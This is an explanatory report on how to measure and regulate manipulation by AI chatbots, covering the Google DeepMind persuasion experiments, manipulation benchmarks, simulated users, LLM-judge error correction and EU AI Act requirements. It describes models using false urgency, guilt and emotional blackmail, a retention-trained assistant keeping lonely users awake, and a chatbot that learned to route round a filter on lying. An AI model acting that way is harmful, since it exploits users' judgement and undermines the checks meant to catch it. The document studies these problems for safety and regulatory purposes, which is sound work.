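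Anthropic has tiers for manipulation, and one of its tests shows how difficult they are to use. The test measured how well its model Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to carry out requests without the usual refusals. This version scored in the range associated with Tier 2, but Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated. Capable models all score near the maximum on a saturated test, so a high score can't distinguish a model that has just reached the tier from one far beyond it. The test also measures skill at running campaigns, which is poor evidence of how a model treats the person it is talking to.

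### Small harms to very many people

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Suppose that an update makes a chatbot slightly more agreeable towards people in despair, and that this leads to one additional death a year for every 5 million users. With 500 million users, that is 100 deaths a year, but each is a separate incident. The 50-death figure is only an example of severe harm, so OpenAI could still decide to count these deaths, but the definition doesn't clearly require it to.

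Lesser harms are even easier to miss. If the same chatbot keeps 2% of its users, or 10 million people, awake for an extra hour a week, no one loses more than an hour of sleep in any incident, but together they lose 520 million hours a year. Even at $5 an hour, that loss comes to $2.6 billion.

Article 5 would probably not cover small harms spread across many people, because the Commission requires a significant effect on each individual. The definition of systemic risk is more promising because it refers to public health and to a model's reach, both of which concern whole populations. The Code also lists the number of users as a source of risk. European law therefore gives regulators a basis for adding up small harms, but the companies' published thresholds are mostly set for catastrophes.

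There are good reasons to concentrate on catastrophes. A safety team has limited time, and a pandemic could kill millions. Nearly every popular product also does some small harm to many people. Television series, for example, keep some viewers up too late. Regulators who add up small harms should also add up small benefits. If the chatbot persuades one user in a million to see a doctor in time to save their life, it saves 500 people a year, five times as many as it kills.

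That last argument would count strongly against banning the chatbot. It does not justify leaving the fault in place, because the company could presumably make the chatbot less agreeable towards people in despair without making it worse at recognising symptoms. A separate threshold for total harm would also leave the work on pandemics alone. It could be based on a simple product:

total harm = people reached × share affected × average harm to each person affected

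A threshold for severe incidents takes little account of the number of people reached, which is enormous for a popular chatbot. The company already knows this number. It can estimate the share affected by testing how often the model manipulates different kinds of users, though no trial of realistic size could detect one extra death among 5 million people. The average harm is the hardest to estimate, because the company would need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

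## Measuring manipulation: behaviour, effect and harm

To estimate the total harm a chatbot does, a developer has to know how often it manipulates people, how often that changes what they do, and how much the change harms them. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative methods under stated conditions. Efficacy is how much contact with a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a baseline. Harm here means outcome harm, the damage that follows.

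Suppose the hotel's sales bot falsely announces "only two rooms left" in 5% of its conversations. That 5% is its propensity. Of the customers who see the claim, 30% book a room, compared with 20% of similar customers who don't see it. The 10-point difference is the claim's efficacy. The harm is whatever customers lose by booking because of the claim, such as a cheaper room elsewhere. If customers learned to ignore such claims, efficacy would fall to zero, but propensity would stay at 5%.

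| Quantity | How to measure it | What a developer can know before release |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Count manipulative replies in test conversations | Most of it, for the situations tested |
| Efficacy | Randomly assign volunteers to the model or a baseline and compare them | Short-term effects on volunteers |
| Harm | Follow users' health, money and relationships, and estimate what would have happened without the model | Very little |

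Harm is the hardest to know in advance, because researchers can't ethically ruin people's finances in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small stakes instead. Their experiments tested whether propensity predicts efficacy. If the link is strong, counting manipulative replies before release might be enough to judge a model's likely effect on people.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

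The nine studies involved 10,101 people, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave an opinion again. The studies covered three domains:

- In public policy, people considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
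- In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
- In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

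The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of learning about the subject. The first group had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a covert goal and told to use manipulative tactics to achieve it. The second group talked to the same model with a covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics, and the model was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third group read static cards and had no contact with AI.

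An LLM judge then searched the model's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the user's surroundings (such as the news media), casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only there. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a goal.

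Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of customers in one group book, their odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If 20% in a second group book, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 1.71, although customers in the first group are only 1.5 times as likely to book. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

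The table compares each AI group with the card group. The first figure in each cell is for the model instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a goal. Chance could explain the results marked with an asterisk.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least halfway from their first answer to the extreme on the same side | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
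| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Agreed to sign a petition or see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Committed money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

The largest figure, 4.76, makes the effect seem bigger than the percentages behind it do. In finance, 49% of people who talked to the instructed model strengthened their existing preference, compared with 17% of those who read the cards, which is a large increase but slightly less than threefold.

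Instructing the model to manipulate made little difference to its efficacy. The two AI groups differed significantly in only three of the twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health. In public policy, the instructed model used cues more than three times as often, but none of the four outcomes differed detectably. There may still be a small difference, since about 49% of people switched sides with the instructed model and 46% with the goal-only model, a gap too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

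People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. Appeals to fear or guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them more often when someone was already resisting. The researchers did not assign these cues at random, so we can't tell from their data whether either explanation is right. They also did not adjust for the number of correlations they examined.

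Other evidence suggests that propensity is a poor guide to efficacy. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, on matters such as investing or loneliness, and rated a related belief before and after. The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations, but the manipulative strategies these methods detected did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models asked to predict the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, which expl, at most, a quarter of the variation. However, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that more intense manipulative framing went with greater susceptibility, that authority and emotional framing had the strongest effects, and that some effects were still present a week later. Whether propensity predicts efficacy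 may therefore depend on the task and on how researchers define the tactics.

### India, the United Kingdom and the United States

Results from one country did not carry over reliably to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. UK and US participants differed from each other in five of twelve, according to the paper's results table. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to agree to an action or commit money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

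This does not establish that the model manipulates Indians more easily. The comparisons between countries pooled all three groups, including the people who had only read cards, so some of the difference may come from how readily people in each country sign petitions or donate in a paid study. To show that the model's effect differs, a study would need to compare each country's AI groups with its card group, then compare those differences between countries. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a British or American trial alone for a product that will be sold in India.

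### Limits of the experiments

The cards were themselves one-sided. Someone assigned to the case for facial recognition read six arguments for it and none against. An odds ratio of 1 therefore means that the model was no more persuasive than slanted cards, which may have been quite persuasive. The health cards, written as focus group reviews, seem to have persuaded many people. Of their readers who could strengthen an existing preference, 58% did so, compared with 17% in finance. King reports that the model was least effective on health topics, but this may be partly because the health cards were more persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it more cautious.

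A conversation also differs from a set of cards in ways unrelated to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people understand the technical details of the investment task. If so, education could explain some of the large effect in finance. Adding a group that talked to a balanced chatbot would help separate the effect of education from that of manipulation.

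None of the participants talked to an ordinary assistant with no covert goal, so the 8.8% does not estimate how often Gemini manipulates people in daily use. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone decide, the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies. The experiments also did not test whether a model had learned in training to manipulate a small group of susceptible users.

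The researchers measured opinions and choices immediately after text-only conversations, and nobody suffered lasting harm. King says Google DeepMind will next study audio, video, images and models that can act for the user, and warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The company has published its materials, so other researchers can repeat the studies with a different model or a better baseline.

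### Benchmarks

Few developers could recruit 10,000 people for every update. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test situations with a standard way of scoring the responses, needs no participants and can measure propensity within hours.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 chatbots on the same 660 prompts, which were written with the help of language models. Three language models judged the answers. The prompts cover six categories, three of which correspond fairly closely to manipulation: sycophancy, fostering a false sense of friendship to retain the user, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. The other three are favouring the developer's own products, pretending to be a person, and producing harmful content.

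On average, 48% of the answers contained the behaviour the prompt tested for. Individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Sneaking appeared in 79% of the answers to prompts that tested for it, and sycophancy in 13%.

Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% is weak evidence of how often users encounter it. The average also includes behaviour that does not necessarily manipulate the user, such as writing instructions for a crime. The judges may not have been neutral, because Google's Gemini rated the brand bias of Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did. All 14 chatbots are now obsolete, and a score can go out of date much sooner. GPT-4o's sycophancy rate was only 16% in a paper published in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released the update that made it notoriously sycophantic.

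Each DarkBench test has one prompt and one answer, so it leaves out tactics that develop over a conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 four-turn scenarios covering emotional support, shopping, civic questions, life planning and unclear rules. GPT-4o played the user, and 13 other models played the assistant. A version of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, such as false urgency, fabrication and encouraging dependence.

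The tactics changed as the conversations went on. Obscuring the issue was more common early on, fabrication and false claims of authority peaked in the middle, and emotional blackmail came mostly near the end. A single-prompt test would have missed most of the emotional blackmail.

Yue and colleagues also scored how well the simulated user resisted. More manipulation went with much less resistance (a correlation of −0.89), which is far from what Google DeepMind found with people. One possible reason is that GPT-4o was both the simulated user and the judge. The judge may be more likely to conclude that the user gave in when it sees many manipulative tactics, and the simulated user may give in because the script makes it vulnerable. The correlation also uses 65 averages instead of individual conversations, which hides much of the variation. The method probably explains at least some of the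 strength of the correlation.

A model also may not have a general tendency to manipulate. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks, including bargaining, selling a product and sorting someone's email. They ranked the models by how manipulative they were on each of the first five tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and about 0 would mean unrelated ones. The model ranked most manipulative in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

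This disagreement arises partly because the tasks measured different things. The sales score counted false or misleading answers, which is propensity, while the debate score measured how far a simulated jury changed its mind, which is closer to efficacy. Six models are also too few for precise rankings, but the result is still a strong reason not to certify a model as "non-manipulative" on the basis of one test. Tests should cover the situations in which a system will be used, such as shopping conversations for a shopping assistant or users saying goodnight to a companion chatbot.

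The sales task's design is also worth copying. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions about a product, and a program checks each answer against a record of the product's features and defects, so the task needs no LLM judge. A program could likewise check the hotel bot's claims about rooms against the booking system, but this method would not work for guilt-tripping or flattery because there is no such record to check them against.

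### What simulated users distort

In most multi-turn benchmarks, a language model simulates the user. This is cheap and exposes no people to manipulation. But simulated users react differently from people, and the tested model then responds to those reactions.

Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with both simulated users and people. When instructed to use manipulative cues, the model used them in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to people. When given only a goal, it used them in 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think the difference probably comes from how simulated participants behave. They also note that simulations allow more adversarial instructions than they could ethically use with people, which might explain some of the difference. A developer who reported only the simulated figure would have reported more than twice the rate found with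 people.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real ChatGPT users' next messages with those simulators wrote at the same point in the conversation. Real users objected after 20.5% of replies that challenged their view and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna objected after 27.1% of replies of each kind. It mainly reacted to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a wrong claim, the simulator, playing the user who had made the claim, objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users.

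In tests of sycophancy and deception, a simulated user who notices most falsehoods will make lying look less effective than it is, and may also steer the conversation back to the truth before the model can build on its error. The problem varies between simulators. Huang found that another GPT model and two Claude models responded to being challenged more like real users, although they objected too often overall.

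Other comparisons found different distortions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative, too similar to one another and too positive in their feedback, and rarely showed realistic frustration. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the tested system's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. Simulated users were least effective as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Simulations may therefore be least reliable for a developer who uses them to avoid the cost of a trial in India.

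Developers can choose a simulator more carefully. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts rated the realism of six candidate simulators without knowing which was which, and the chosen one was used to test every model. Using the same simulator makes comparisons fairer, but its remaining faults affect every score.

Simulated users are better suited to measuring propensity than efficacy. In the 2024 experiments on user feedback, for example, the matched pairs had to display traits such as dependence convincingly, but they didn't need to change their minds as a person would. Simulated users would have to do that to show how many people a tactic would persuade. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) similarly concludes that simulations can suggest problems to investigate but don't reliably estimate effect sizes.

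### When the LLM judge makes mistakes

Most of these propensity scores depend on an LLM judge, whose errors matter more the rarer manipulation is. Two figures describe them. Sensitivity is the share of manipulative replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean replies that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative. In 10,000 replies, the judge would produce these results:

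| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.85% of the replies, almost six times the true rate of 1%, and only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. There are 99 clean replies for every manipulative one, so even a small error rate on the clean replies produces more flags than the manipulative replies do.

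Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, or 1%. The correction recovers the overall rate but does not identify which 90 flags are right, so someone still has to read the flagged cases.

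The correction matters most for low rates. If the same error rates applied to the Google DeepMind results, the instructed model's rate would fall only from 30.3% to 29.8%, but the goal-only model's would fall from 8.8% to 4.5%. The instructed model would then have used cues more than six times as often as the goal-only model, instead of about three times.

A developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, and small errors in specificity greatly change the estimated true rate. If the judge's specificity were 94.5% instead of 95%, the 5.85% flagged rate would imply a true rate of 0.4%. At 95.5%, it would imply 1.6%. To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 7,300 labelled clean replies. Running the judge on millions more conversations would not reduce this uncertainty, because it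 comes from the limited number of labelled replies.

The corrected rate can even be negative, which is impossible for a real rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the flagged rate is lower than the assumed rate of false alarms, as it would be in the example with a specificity of 94%. A negative result may mean that manipulation is very rare or that the judge's error rates are wrong, but the test can't show which.

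An insensitive judge, by contrast, makes manipulation look rarer than it is. If a judge catches only one manipulative reply in five and never raises a false alarm, it will report a rate of 1% when the true rate is 5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges monitoring AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a judge is uninformative. In one of its cases, the judge flagged nothing, so there was no positive flag rate to correct for missed cases.

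Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge more carefully than most. On clear examples labelled by experts, it found 94% of the cues, and 93% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that nearly 40% of the examples contained the cue. But if cues occurred in 1% of replies and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

On difficult examples, the judge agreed with human labels 57% of the time. The humans also disagreed with one another. On a small sample of these cases, agreement between experts and laypeople was −0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15. The corrected rate is therefore only an estimate of what the chosen labellers would have found. If experts and ordinary users disagree about whether a reply exploits guilt, each group's labels will give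 a different "true" rate.

Comparing two models adds a further risk, because the judge's errors may depend on which model wrote the reply. Lee and colleagues show that one set of labels can be used in new conditions if the errors depend only on whether a reply really has the property in question. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test with biology questions in which this condition failed, because a judge was much better at marking one model's answers than another's. Using the same correction for both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

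The same could happen after an update to a chatbot. Suppose the new version manipulates in 2% of its replies instead of 1%, but writes more plainly, so that the judge's specificity rises from 95% to 97%. The flagged rate falls from 5.85% to 4.74%, and the developer reports an improvement even though manipulation has doubled. Labelling a fresh sample from each version would reveal the mistake, but it would require more human work for every release.

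### What a low score says about "material distortion"

Under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, material distortion involves both impaired judgement and a changed decision. A propensity score does not measure either.

A low score, properly corrected, is still useful evidence that the tested techniques are rare in the tested situations, and it may help a provider show that it took precautions. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot that has different instructions, speaks another language or remembers its users.

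Manipulation that targets a small group of users barely affects a chatbot's average rate of manipulation. If a chatbot manipulates in 5% of its replies to the most susceptible 2% of users and never manipulates anyone else, its overall rate is 0.1%, assuming everyone receives the same number of replies.

The score also depends on what the judge looks for. The eight cues in the Google DeepMind studies do not include flattery or leaving out inconvenient facts. An assistant that omitted whatever favoured one party could score zero. A companion chatbot that kept people talking by hinting that it had one more thing to say might also score zero.

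A low propensity score does not mean that the model leaves people's decisions unchanged. When given only a goal, Gemini used manipulative cues in fewer than one in eleven replies, yet 46% of the people it tried to win over on a policy switched sides, compared with 31% of those who read cards. This does not prove material distortion, because they may have switched for good reasons. A high propensity score does not show that the model changes decisions either, since people may see through the tactics or resent them.

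To show distortion, a researcher would have to connect the tactic to both the impaired judgement and the changed decision. This is fairly easy for the hotel bot, because the researcher could randomly remove the false claim from some conversations, then ask all the customers how many rooms they thought were left and record who booked. If the claim raised bookings from 20% to 30%, and the customers who saw it believed that the hotel was nearly full, it would have misinformed them and changed what some of them did. With a propensity of 5%, the bot would make the claim to 5,000 customers in 100,000 conversations, and about 500 of them would book because of it.

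## Turning a legal duty into a testable requirement

A researcher can test the hotel bot's false claim because it is clear what to count, which customers to compare and what the bot should have told them instead. Article 5's ban on materially distorting behaviour specifies none of these. An engineer deciding whether to release an update needs to know which test to run and which result would stop the release.

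Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant with 50 million users, most of them adults. The assistant remembers earlier conversations. The company trains it on 30-day retention, so a reply scores well if the user is still active 30 days later, and releases a new version every Monday. Nobody at the company wants to manipulate anyone, but after a year the assistant has had three effects:

- When lonely users say goodnight, it hints that it has one more thing to tell them, and they stay up.
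- People who use it daily come to prefer its advice to their friends'.
- When users ask whether to cancel their subscription, it exaggerates what they would lose.

The training schedule makes such habits hard to remove. A retention score takes 30 days to arrive, so each version is trained on conversations with a version at least five releases older. If the company removes the goodnight hint this week, it will spend the next month training on conversations in which the hint still worked, and the hint may come back. Passing one test after the repair is therefore weak evidence that the hint is gone for good.

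### Ten things the rule has to fix

A requirement is testable if two competent people who apply it separately would usually agree on whether the product passed. Someone has to make ten decisions before a requirement on manipulation can meet that standard.

| Field | What it settles | What the company could do if the rule left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Which version, with which settings | Test the bare model without its memory |
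| Responsible party | Who runs the test and answers for the result | Blame the businesses that resell the assistant |
| Behaviour or outcome | What to count | Count complaints, which attached users rarely make |
| Population | Whose results must pass separately | Average the lonely users with everyone else |
| Baseline | What to compare the product with | Compare it with last week's version |
| Threshold | How much is too much | Call whatever it finds immaterial |
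| Confidence | How sure the result must be | Test 50 people and find nothing |
| Time window | When to measure | Measure on the first day, before any drift |
| Trigger for retesting | Which changes cancel a pass | Rely on a January pass for 51 later versions |
| Evidence to keep | Which records must survive | Delete the training scores |

The baseline needs the most thought. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. That baseline suits a propagandist who uses a model against other people, but the assistant's users are not trying to harm anyone. A better baseline for them is the same assistant without the training or memory that may be causing the harm. As with the video app, the baseline has to stay fixed. If the rule instead allowed manipulation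 to rise by up to 1 percentage point over the previous version, a company could release a new version every week that added 0.9 points, and be about 47 points worse after a year without failing a test.

Confidence matters because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The hotel bot's false claim raised bookings from 20% to 30%, but a test with 50 customers in each group would usually not find a statistically significant difference. A rule that forbids only proven effects therefore gives companies a reason to run weak tests. If the company instead has to show that the effect is below a limit, a small test will usually fail to show this, so the company has a reason to run a larger one.

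### A sample policy with a blank in it

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample safety policy for developers to adapt, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, which requires measurable risk tiers. In the sample, a model reaches the first tier for cyber-attacks if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, and the second tier if it can solve challenges that would take 40 hours. For harmful manipulation, the sample quotes the Code's definition but leaves the tier blank, with a note that the developer should define a measurable one.

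An earlier version from METR, based on the Code's third draft, did have a tier. A model reached it if it could demonstrably manipulate people "at scale" into harmful actions they would not otherwise take, for example by exploiting cognitive vulnerabilities. METR noted that this definition was vague and that developers should make it more specific.

The earlier tier named an outcome and implied a baseline, but it had no number, time window or level of confidence. Cyber tiers are easier to write because a hacking challenge has a right answer and its difficulty can be measured by the time an expert needs, whereas manipulation has no right answer and no comparable measure of difficulty. Both evaluations that METR suggested for manipulation measure how persuasive a model's writing is, not whether it manipulates.

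The sample is more useful on retesting. It has developers run light tests after each training stage that follows the main one, so the assistant would be tested every week, and repeat the full assessment when a model's propensities change materially. However, one of its suggested safeguards is to avoid training a model to influence opinions secretly, and this company could truthfully say that it never tried to do that.

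### What the standards bodies offer

Technical standards often supply the numbers that a law leaves out. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the AI Act. If the European Commission finds that a standard reflects the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply (European Commission, *General FAQ*). In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to speed up the most delayed drafts so that key standards would be available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026).

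These standards are unlikely to help with manipulation. According to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the European Union presentation circulated to member states, they support the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, treats the practices banned by Article 5 separately from those requirements. A company therefore can't expect to be presumed compliant with Article 5 just because it follows a standard for high-risk systems.

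The closest work is ISO/IEC 25029, an international draft standard on AI-enhanced nudging that ISO's members are still reviewing. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, the draft contains requirements for responsible design and "key indicators" for specific examples. The scope published in BSI's *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging* also includes a methodology. Neither description mentions numerical limits, and a standard about nudges may fit the goodnight hint better than a long argument about a subscription.

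NIST, the American standards institute, offers a more general method. Its playbook, which METR cites, suggests estimating a risk by multiplying its impact by its likelihood. To apply this to manipulation, the company would have to estimate both numbers itself. As of early December 2026, none of these organisations appears to have published a metric for manipulation that a regulator could adopt.

### Four drafting styles

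Legislators and companies have mostly drafted rules on manipulation in four ways. Each kind of rule becomes a less reliable test once companies work to pass it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

| Style | How easy is it to prove a breach? | How could a company game it? | What legitimate persuasion could it catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden features | Easy, often from a transcript | Use a tactic that is not on the list | Praise and encouragement |
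| Test of effects | Hard, usually needs an experiment | Choose a favourable baseline or time window | Good teaching, if every changed mind counts |
| Limit on capability | Moderate, needs laboratory tests | Test the model half-heartedly | Skilled honest argument, if the test measures persuasiveness |
| Duty to run a process | Easy, from the company's documents | Choose tests that find nothing | Little, since it forbids no particular reply |

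Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), now law, lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that companies must take reasonable measures to keep away from minors, and some are easier to recognise than others. Most people could recognise in a transcript a chatbot simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave. Another listed technique is "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objects that courts would have to argue about the tone, context and intent of such praise, and asks for testable requirements on product features instead. The list also includes prompting a user to return for emotional support, which could apply to a chatbot that asks a distressed teenager to check in again tomorrow.

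A chatbot can easily learn to evade a list of banned tactics during training, even if nobody at the company intends it. In the 2024 experiments on user feedback, a filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, so it learned to talk customers out of their trips instead. Washington's list is open-ended, which should help, but the general definition covers only techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship. The state would therefore have to prove that an unlisted tactic had that effect.

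Rules that refer to purpose create another loophole. Illinois bill *SB3262* would restrict rewards that arrive on an unpredictable schedule "with the purpose of maximizing user engagement time". If an assistant had learned to give compliments at unpredictable intervals, the company could argue that nobody had planned a schedule and that its aim was to maximise retention, not engagement time.

A test based on effects does not require proof of what an interface's designers intended. California privacy law, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes it, defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy". But as with "material", someone still has to choose how large a "substantial" effect must be and what baseline to measure it against.

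Most of AI companies' own safety policies compare the results of model evaluations with a threshold for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That comparison makes sense for a model that a government might use to run fake accounts, but it is a poor fit for the assistant, because retention training mainly changes what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

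California's new law on chatbots' risks to children requires companies to run a process, including a risk assessment that GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) describes as yearly. A mid-2026 version, summarised by CalMatters, also required companies to report the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm". In the July version, psychological harm counted only if it was "severe and reasonably foreseeable" for a reasonable child. A company could follow such a process perfectly and never check for the goodnight hint, because losing half an hour of sleep isn't severe.

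For the assistant, the most promising rule is a duty to run a process in which the regulator, not the company, fixes the ten fields. The company would still have to produce the evidence, which is the main advantage of a process duty, but it could no longer choose an easy test. A short list of prohibitions could also cover conduct with almost no legitimate use, such as obstructing a user who has asked to leave.

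### Three requirements for the assistant

The duty "must not materially distort behaviour" could become the three requirements below. All the numbers are illustrative, and no law sets them. Each requirement applies to the assistant as users get it, including its memory and standing instructions, and the developer is responsible for meeting it. The developer has to show with 95% confidence that the effect is below the limit.

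| Field | Side effects of training | Drift in preferences | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to count | Manipulative replies when a user says goodbye or asks for advice | Share of ten everyday problems that a user would take to the assistant before any person | People who reverse their decision about cancelling after reading a neutral fact sheet |
| Population | Simulated users in matched pairs, lonely and not lonely; each group must pass | New adult users who said at sign-up that they did not want to rely on it more | Adult subscribers who volunteer |
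| Baseline | The same model before any retention training | Randomly chosen users whose assistant has no memory or retention training | Volunteers whose assistant has instructions to set out both sides |
| Limit | Less than 1 point above baseline | Less than 3 points above baseline | Less than 5 points above baseline |
| Time window | One conversation | 26 weeks | The same day |
| Approximate size | 24,000 conversations per group and version | 1,700 people per group | 620 people per group |
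| Retest | Every weekly release | A new trial every quarter | Every quarter, and before any change to the training reward, memory or instructions |
| Evidence to keep | Every run, with transcripts and the judge's labels | Group assignments, sign-up answers and results for people who left | Conversations, fact sheets and both decisions |

The test for side effects compares two versions of the model, so most of an imperfect LLM judge's false alarms cancel out. The judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, flags 5.85% of replies when 1% are manipulative and would flag 6.70% if 2% were. Dividing the difference of 0.85 points by 0.85, as in the earlier correction, gives the true rise of 1 point. The developer therefore doesn't need a very precise estimate of specificity. However, the judge must make errors at the same rate on both versions, so people should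 still label a sample from each to check this.

At 24,000 conversations, a harmless version would pass about 99 times in 100. Testing two groups every week makes 104 comparisons a year, so even a harmless product would fail about one of them by chance. Rerunning the test creates the opposite risk of passing by chance. A version exactly at the limit would pass only one test in 20, but a developer who could quietly run the test 14 times would have about an even chance of at least one pass. The developer therefore has to keep every run, including the failures.

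The drift requirement has to allow for welcome changes. Someone may start using the assistant for tax questions and be glad they did. The count will exclude many such cases if it includes only people who said in advance that they didn't want to rely on the assistant more. But people can also change their minds for good reasons, so a failure should lead to an investigation and not automatically to a fine.

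The trial must also follow people who stop using the assistant. Retention training is meant to reduce how many people leave, so comparing only the remaining users would compare two differently selected groups. Participants receive 26 versions over 26 weeks, so the result describes the company's way of updating the assistant rather than any single version. This partly solves the problem of studies that finish after the product has changed, but the trial would still be too slow to stop one bad update.

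The requirement for live conversation is meant to separate persuasion from distortion. A subscriber who stays because of true and relevant facts should usually keep that choice after reading a neutral fact sheet. A subscriber who stays because the assistant exaggerated what she would lose is more likely to reverse the choice. An independent body would have to write the fact sheet, since the company might leave out the same facts as the assistant. The test may miss some distortion, because people like to appear consistent and may defend a decision they now regret.

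This test needs 1,240 people, fewer than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied in six days. The sample sizes for both studies with people give a product with no effect a 90% chance of passing, assuming about 10% of people reverse their decision anyway and individual answers in the drift trial vary by about 30 points.

### The assistant under four existing rules

Now suppose that the goodnight hint works on 2% of adult users, or a million people, and makes each of them lose two hours of sleep a week. The table shows whether four rules cover this harm, assuming that the company has signed the Code of Practice and adopted a copy of Google's framework, and that its model is large enough for the Code to apply.

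| Rule | Scope | Trigger | Threshold | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
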